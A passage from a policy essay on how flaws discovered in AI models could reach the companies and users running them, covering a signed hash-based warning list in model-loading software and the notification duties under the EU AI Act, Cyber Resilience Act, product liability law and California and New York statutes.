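2. The program downloads the list once a day and checks a digital signature to make sure it is genuine.
3. When someone adds a model, the program calculates the hashes of its files and stores them.
4. The program compares the stored hashes with the list at each load and shows the notice if it finds a match.

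With ten thousand entries, each containing a 64-character hash and a 500-character notice, the list would take up less than 6 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a typical language model. The comparison happens on the user's own machine, so nobody else learns which models the user runs, which is a large advantage over registration. This method also reaches people who got the model from a mirror.

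The main weakness is that a hash matches only an exact copy. The method would work best for hobbyists, many of whom download the same few compressed versions of a popular model, if someone adds those files to the list. It would miss a company's private fine-tuned version unless the program also recorded the parent model. Suppose half of all deployments use a program with the check, and 60% of those run a listed file. The warning could then reach 30% of deployments, compared with 10% in the earlier illustration. If each of the other five steps still succeeded 90% of the time, about 18% of deployments would be fixed instead of 6%.

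A warning also works only if someone reads it. On a laptop, the user is usually there when the model loads, but a company's server may load it automatically at night and write the warning to a log file that nobody opens. The program should also show the warning on the administrator's screen and, if the company has set this up, email it to the security team. Like a hosting company, the program should refuse to run the model only in extreme cases.

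People would soon ignore a warning that appeared every time they loaded the model, as doctors ignore many prescribing alerts. It would be enough to show the warning once for each flaw, until someone marks it as dealt with. The list would also have to stay short. If its maintainers added every model that sometimes invents facts, practically every model would trigger a warning.

The most serious objection is that someone who took control of the list could send everyone a false warning at once, with a link to a harmful "corrected" model. The flaws in Ollama's Windows updater show that this kind of channel can be unsafe. Signatures reduce the risk, and so would limiting notices to plain text and never letting the program replace a model automatically.

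Like a list kept by Hugging Face, this list would need rules to stop companies from using it against competitors. A government might also press for warnings about models that give answers it dislikes. The list's keepers would need to publish the evidence for each entry and let the model's developer appeal, and the program should let users choose a different list or none.

The makers of these programs have little reason to build the check unless their users ask for it. Ollama left it to an outsider to get an identifier for a flaw in its own software, so it may not volunteer to warn people about flaws in other companies' models. A large business customer could make the check a condition of using the program. The makers could start by covering a few dozen of the most popular model files, warning only about flaws that someone other than the finder has confirmed, and counting how many users mark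 each warning as dealt with.

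## European and American law: who has to be told

The maker of a program that loads AI models has little reason to build in warnings about flaws in other companies' models. A legal duty could give it a reason, but lawmakers have mostly told companies to report to the authorities. The EU's main laws on AI and software do not clearly require the developer of a free open-weight model to tell deployers about a flaw in the model's behaviour, and neither do the two American state laws on the most advanced AI.

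Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever puts an AI model or system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the finished system. A software company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model is therefore a provider, and the employers who buy the tool are deployers. For clarity, this section calls the company that made the model the developer, the software company the product maker and the employer the customer. The Act regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly, and these include AI for hiring, education, credit checks and medical devices.

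| Law | Trigger | Who acts | Recipients | Deadline | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027) | A high-risk system breaks the Act's rules | Product maker | Distributors and customers; authorities if people are at risk | Immediately | No exemption for a high-risk product |
| AI Act, Article 53 (since August 2025) | Any general-purpose model on the market | Developer | Product makers; authorities on request | None; documents must stay up to date | Exempt if free and open source, except the most capable |
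| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Serious incident | Developer of one of the most capable models | EU and national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No exemption |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (since September 2026) | Attackers exploit a security hole, or a severe security incident | Manufacturer | Authorities and users | 24 hours for the first report to authorities | Non-commercial software exempt; unclear whether weights count as software |
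| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | Developer of a very large model | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | Large developer | State office | 72 hours | No exemption |

### The product maker's duty to warn customers

Article 20 of the AI Act comes closest to a product recall. A maker that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. The maker must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its customers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the maker must also investigate the causes and inform the national authorities.

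The company that has this duty can carry it out, because a product maker usually knows who pays for its product. But the company does not have to inform a job applicant rejected by a flawed tool.

Article 20 does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

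Products already on sale by then get a further concession. According to the preamble to the amending law, a maker can keep selling the same type of system without meeting the high-risk rules as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool first sold in early 2027 could therefore contain a flawed model for years without its maker having to tell customers under Article 20. A significant change of design ends the concession, and replacing the model might count as one. The maker would then take on all the high-risk duties by fixing the flaw, which is a reason not to fix it. Regulators could remove this disincentive by stating that a safety fix alone is not a significant change.

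Product makers will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone may have died and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Such a report could reveal a flaw in a model that many other products use, so authorities should ask which model the product uses.

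### What the developer owes the product maker

A product maker can warn its customers about a flaw only if it knows about the flaw. The developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) must give product makers documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. A newly discovered flaw is a limitation, so the developer should arguably add it. But the duty is to "make available" the information, so a developer could comply by updating the documentation without alerting product makers to the change.

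Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to answer a product maker's request for documentation within 14 days, according to DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models*. This commitment helps only a product maker that already has a reason to request documentation.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, and its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. An open-weight model whose licence forbids some uses may not qualify. The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

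DeepSeek-R1 probably falls below that line. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Training R1's base model took a third of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the later training that produced R1 probably did not close the gap. R1 also has a permissive licence, so unless the European Commission designated it as a systemic risk, DeepSeek would have no duty under Article 53 to tell product makers about the insecure code.

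The exemption does not cover the public summary of training data. In a case like Stable Diffusion 1.5, where someone finds illegal images in a dataset, a deployer could check whether its model's summary lists that dataset.

Article 25 contains two rules that look more promising, and both start to apply when Article 20 does. The first requires the maker of a high-risk product and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and help that the maker needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The 2026 amendments also introduced fines for breaking this rule.

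It is unclear how the rule would work for a company that downloads a model from Hugging Face, because the company signs nothing with the developer, and the developer may not know the company exists. The developer could attach standard terms to the download, with a field for a contact address and a promise to report serious flaws. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers, which could include both the field and the promise.

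The second rule, which is new, applies when a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". This is the Act's clearest requirement to tell the next company about flaws, but it refers to AI systems, so it may not cover a developer that released only weights. The original provider can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the licence might be enough.

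Makers of derivative models seldom take on a developer's duties. The general test is whether they used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If they can't estimate the original's computing power, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ calculations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations, roughly one seven-thousandth of that threshold. A hobbyist who compresses a model for laptops uses even less.

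Since July 2026, product makers have been able to complain to the European Commission about a developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But they cannot complain about a flaw they don't know about, and an exempt developer breaks no rule by not disclosing it.

### Serious incidents and the code of practice

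The developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the part of the voluntary code that covers these models. It sets deadlines that run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

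- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

The developer has to describe the harm, the chain of events and its own response, and may recommend steps for the authorities. It does not have to say whether it has told deployers. Adding that question to the form would take almost no effort and would make developers think about the answer.

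These deadlines start only after something has gone wrong. If researchers find in the lab that a model writes insecure code, but nobody has yet attacked a website built with it, there is no incident to report.

The code requires developers to act on risks as well as incidents. If a developer can no longer consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, it must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, a recall can be little more than a request to stop using them, which works only if it reaches those people.

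Özcan and colleagues describe the code as encouraging developers of open-weight models to communicate risks to downstream users. But the code's measures on monitoring, safety mitigations and incident reports don't commit developers to contacting deployers. Developers agree to tell deployers where to report incidents, but those reports go to the developer. They also agree to publish summaries of their risk reports, with updates, when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, though few product makers are likely to read them.

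Monitoring can also end too early. Under the code, it lasts until the developer stops making the model available on the market. A developer that withdraws a dangerous model could therefore stop looking for signs of harm while thousands of copies are still running.

The code is more helpful on publication. Developers must give some outside evaluators free access to their models, and cannot delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. That limit is about six weeks, less than half the 90 days that software researchers often allow.

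### A new duty to correct reported misuse

On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as those that foreseeably produce such images without much technical modification and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

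Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributed the system, and the law's preamble gives open-source releases as an example. The provider of a downloadable image generator cannot block a user, but it can publish a filter and tell the people who run the system to install it. The law does not list such a warning as a requirement, but a provider that did nothing after reports of abuse would have a hard time showing that it had taken reasonable steps.

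A business that uses such a system for lawful pictures does not break the ban, even if the system's safeguards are inadequate. So it has no legal deadline of its own for replacing the system, and it depends on the provider to tell it about the problem.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, is the law that most directly requires a warning to users. Under Article 14, which has applied since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. It must also inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The Act sets no fixed deadline for telling users, but the authorities may inform them if the manufacturer is too slow.

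The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code. Ollama is code, but a model's weights are numbers that a program reads, so it is debatable whether a file of weights counts as a product. The Digital Omnibus confirms that high-risk AI systems can fall under the Act, but does not settle whether weights on their own do.

Most flaws in model behaviour would not trigger the duty anyway, because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. R1's insecure code for Tibetan customers does not meet this test, though a hidden trigger that attackers were using to take over AI agents might.

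Even the memory leak in Ollama would not have met the test in May 2026, when CISA knew of no attacks. Another rule in the same Act is more relevant to that case. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to publish information about vulnerabilities once they have fixed them, so they could no longer release a fix without telling users what it was for.

The Act does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use, have lighter duties and face no fines.

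### Liability for a known defect

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not require anyone to issue a warning, but it makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid liability for flaws they leave unfixed. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to anything that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that its product was probably not defective when it went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from the lack of a safety update that the manufacturer could have supplied.

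Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Suppose a model's developer publishes a warning, and three months later a letter-writing tool built on the model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and a patient is injured. If the tool's maker could still update its product, it would have trouble using this defence, even if it had never read the warning. Product makers therefore have a financial reason to look for warnings about the models they use.

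The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product and the software is defective, the company is liable rather than the software's developer. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a large firm that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid services, and the courts will probably have to decide.

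American courts have a more direct rule, though it varies from state to state. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable person would have done so. It gives four conditions for this:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
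2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

It is unsettled whether weights are a product and whether someone who gives them away is a seller. Even if both are true, the second condition favors developers that cannot identify their users. A developer that gates its model and collects email addresses can identify its users, so it may owe them a warning. One that allows anonymous downloads has a good argument that it owes no warning. A rule written for AI should at least not leave the more careful developer worse off.

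### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 30 times the estimate for R1's base model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers a few extreme events, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

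The law does not require developers to notify deployers of an incident. Starting in 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary, but it will combine the reports anonymously, so a deployer could not tell from it which model to stop using.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, applies from 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but it too does not require them to tell deployers. Neither law exempts open-weight models, but both have size limits that exclude most of them.

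### A flawed model inside a hiring product

Suppose a small developer in the EU publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence. The model is too small to count as a systemic risk. A software company builds a hiring tool on it and sells the tool to 300 employers. The developer then discovers the model gives applicants much lower scores if their CVs mention a serious illness. The table compares the duties under the AI Act today with those in March 2028. It assumes the tool first went on sale that year and so gets no concession.

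| From | To | December 2026 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Software company | No duty to warn | Whatever their written agreement requires, if they have one |
| Developer | AI Office | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Developer | Makers of derivatives | No duty to warn | No general duty to warn |
| Software company | The 300 employers | No duty to warn | Must inform them immediately |
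| Software company | National authorities | No duty to report | Must inform them of the risk |
| Employers | Applicants | No duty to tell them of the flaw | No duty to tell them of the flaw |

In 2028, one message from the developer could lead to 300 legally required warnings. But the software company's duty begins only when it has reason to think something is wrong. If the developer posts a note on the model's page and the company runs a stored copy, it may never see the note, and the employers will go on rejecting people who have been ill.

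The software company could also learn of the pattern from an employer, since Article 26 requires an employer that suspects such a risk to inform the company. But the employer would have to look for a difference in scores that, much like the problem with R1's insecure code, can't be seen in any single case.

If the model did count as a systemic risk, the developer would have to keep its documentation up to date for the software company. Once the developer learned that the model had led to unlawful discrimination, it would also have to report this to the AI Office, within 15 days if it had signed the code. Even after that report, the software company might not know about the flaw.

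A rejected job applicant could not sue under the Product Liability Directive, because it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination on its own. Equality law forbids employers to discriminate, whichever software they use, so an employer could face a claim over a flaw that nobody had to tell it about.

### Should developers have to notify deployers?

The main argument for a duty is that the developer is often the first to know and can easily tell others. An email to the hiring company would take minutes, whereas the company might need thousands of test applications to discover the flaw. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep quiet. Car makers have one too, which is why American law doesn't let them decide whether to tell people. A duty would also make Article 20 work as intended, because the product maker would have the information it needs to warn its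 customers.

Open-source developers can object that many of them are volunteers. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model has no list of users, no lawyer and no income from it, and may have moved on by the time someone finds a flaw. If the student could be fined for failing to reach a company that downloaded the model anonymously, the safest choice would be not to publish, or to publish under a false name. Deployers would then lose useful models or have nobody to contact. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument in *Recital 89* of the AI Act, which says that people who share free AI components, other than general-purpose models, should not have to meet duties towards the companies that use them, but should be encouraged to write model cards.

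This is a strong objection to making every uploader find every user, but it is much weaker against making a large company email the people whose addresses it already has. Google and DeepSeek are not volunteers, and they can send those emails just as easily when the weights are free.

A reasonable law would therefore base a developer's duties on what it can do. A company that releases a model commercially and confirms a serious flaw could have five working days to put a notice on the model's page, send it to a public register and email every deployer whose address it holds. It would not have to search for anyone else. A volunteer who receives a credible report would only have to add a line to the model card, or let the model hub do so, and would not be fined for failing to reach a user. EU lawmakers have already made a similar distinction in the Cyber Resilience Act, which has lighter rules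 for stewards.

A duty to warn only about known flaws would give developers a reason to test less, so it should also cover credible reports from outsiders, as the phrase "has reason to consider" in Article 20 does for product makers. A developer afraid of a fine might also send a notice about every minor fault, and deployers would soon learn to ignore the notices. The law would therefore have to define a serious flaw narrowly, for instance as one that deployers would not already expect and that can injure people, expose their data or deny them a job. R1's insecure code would qualify, but Gemma's general tendency to invent facts would not.
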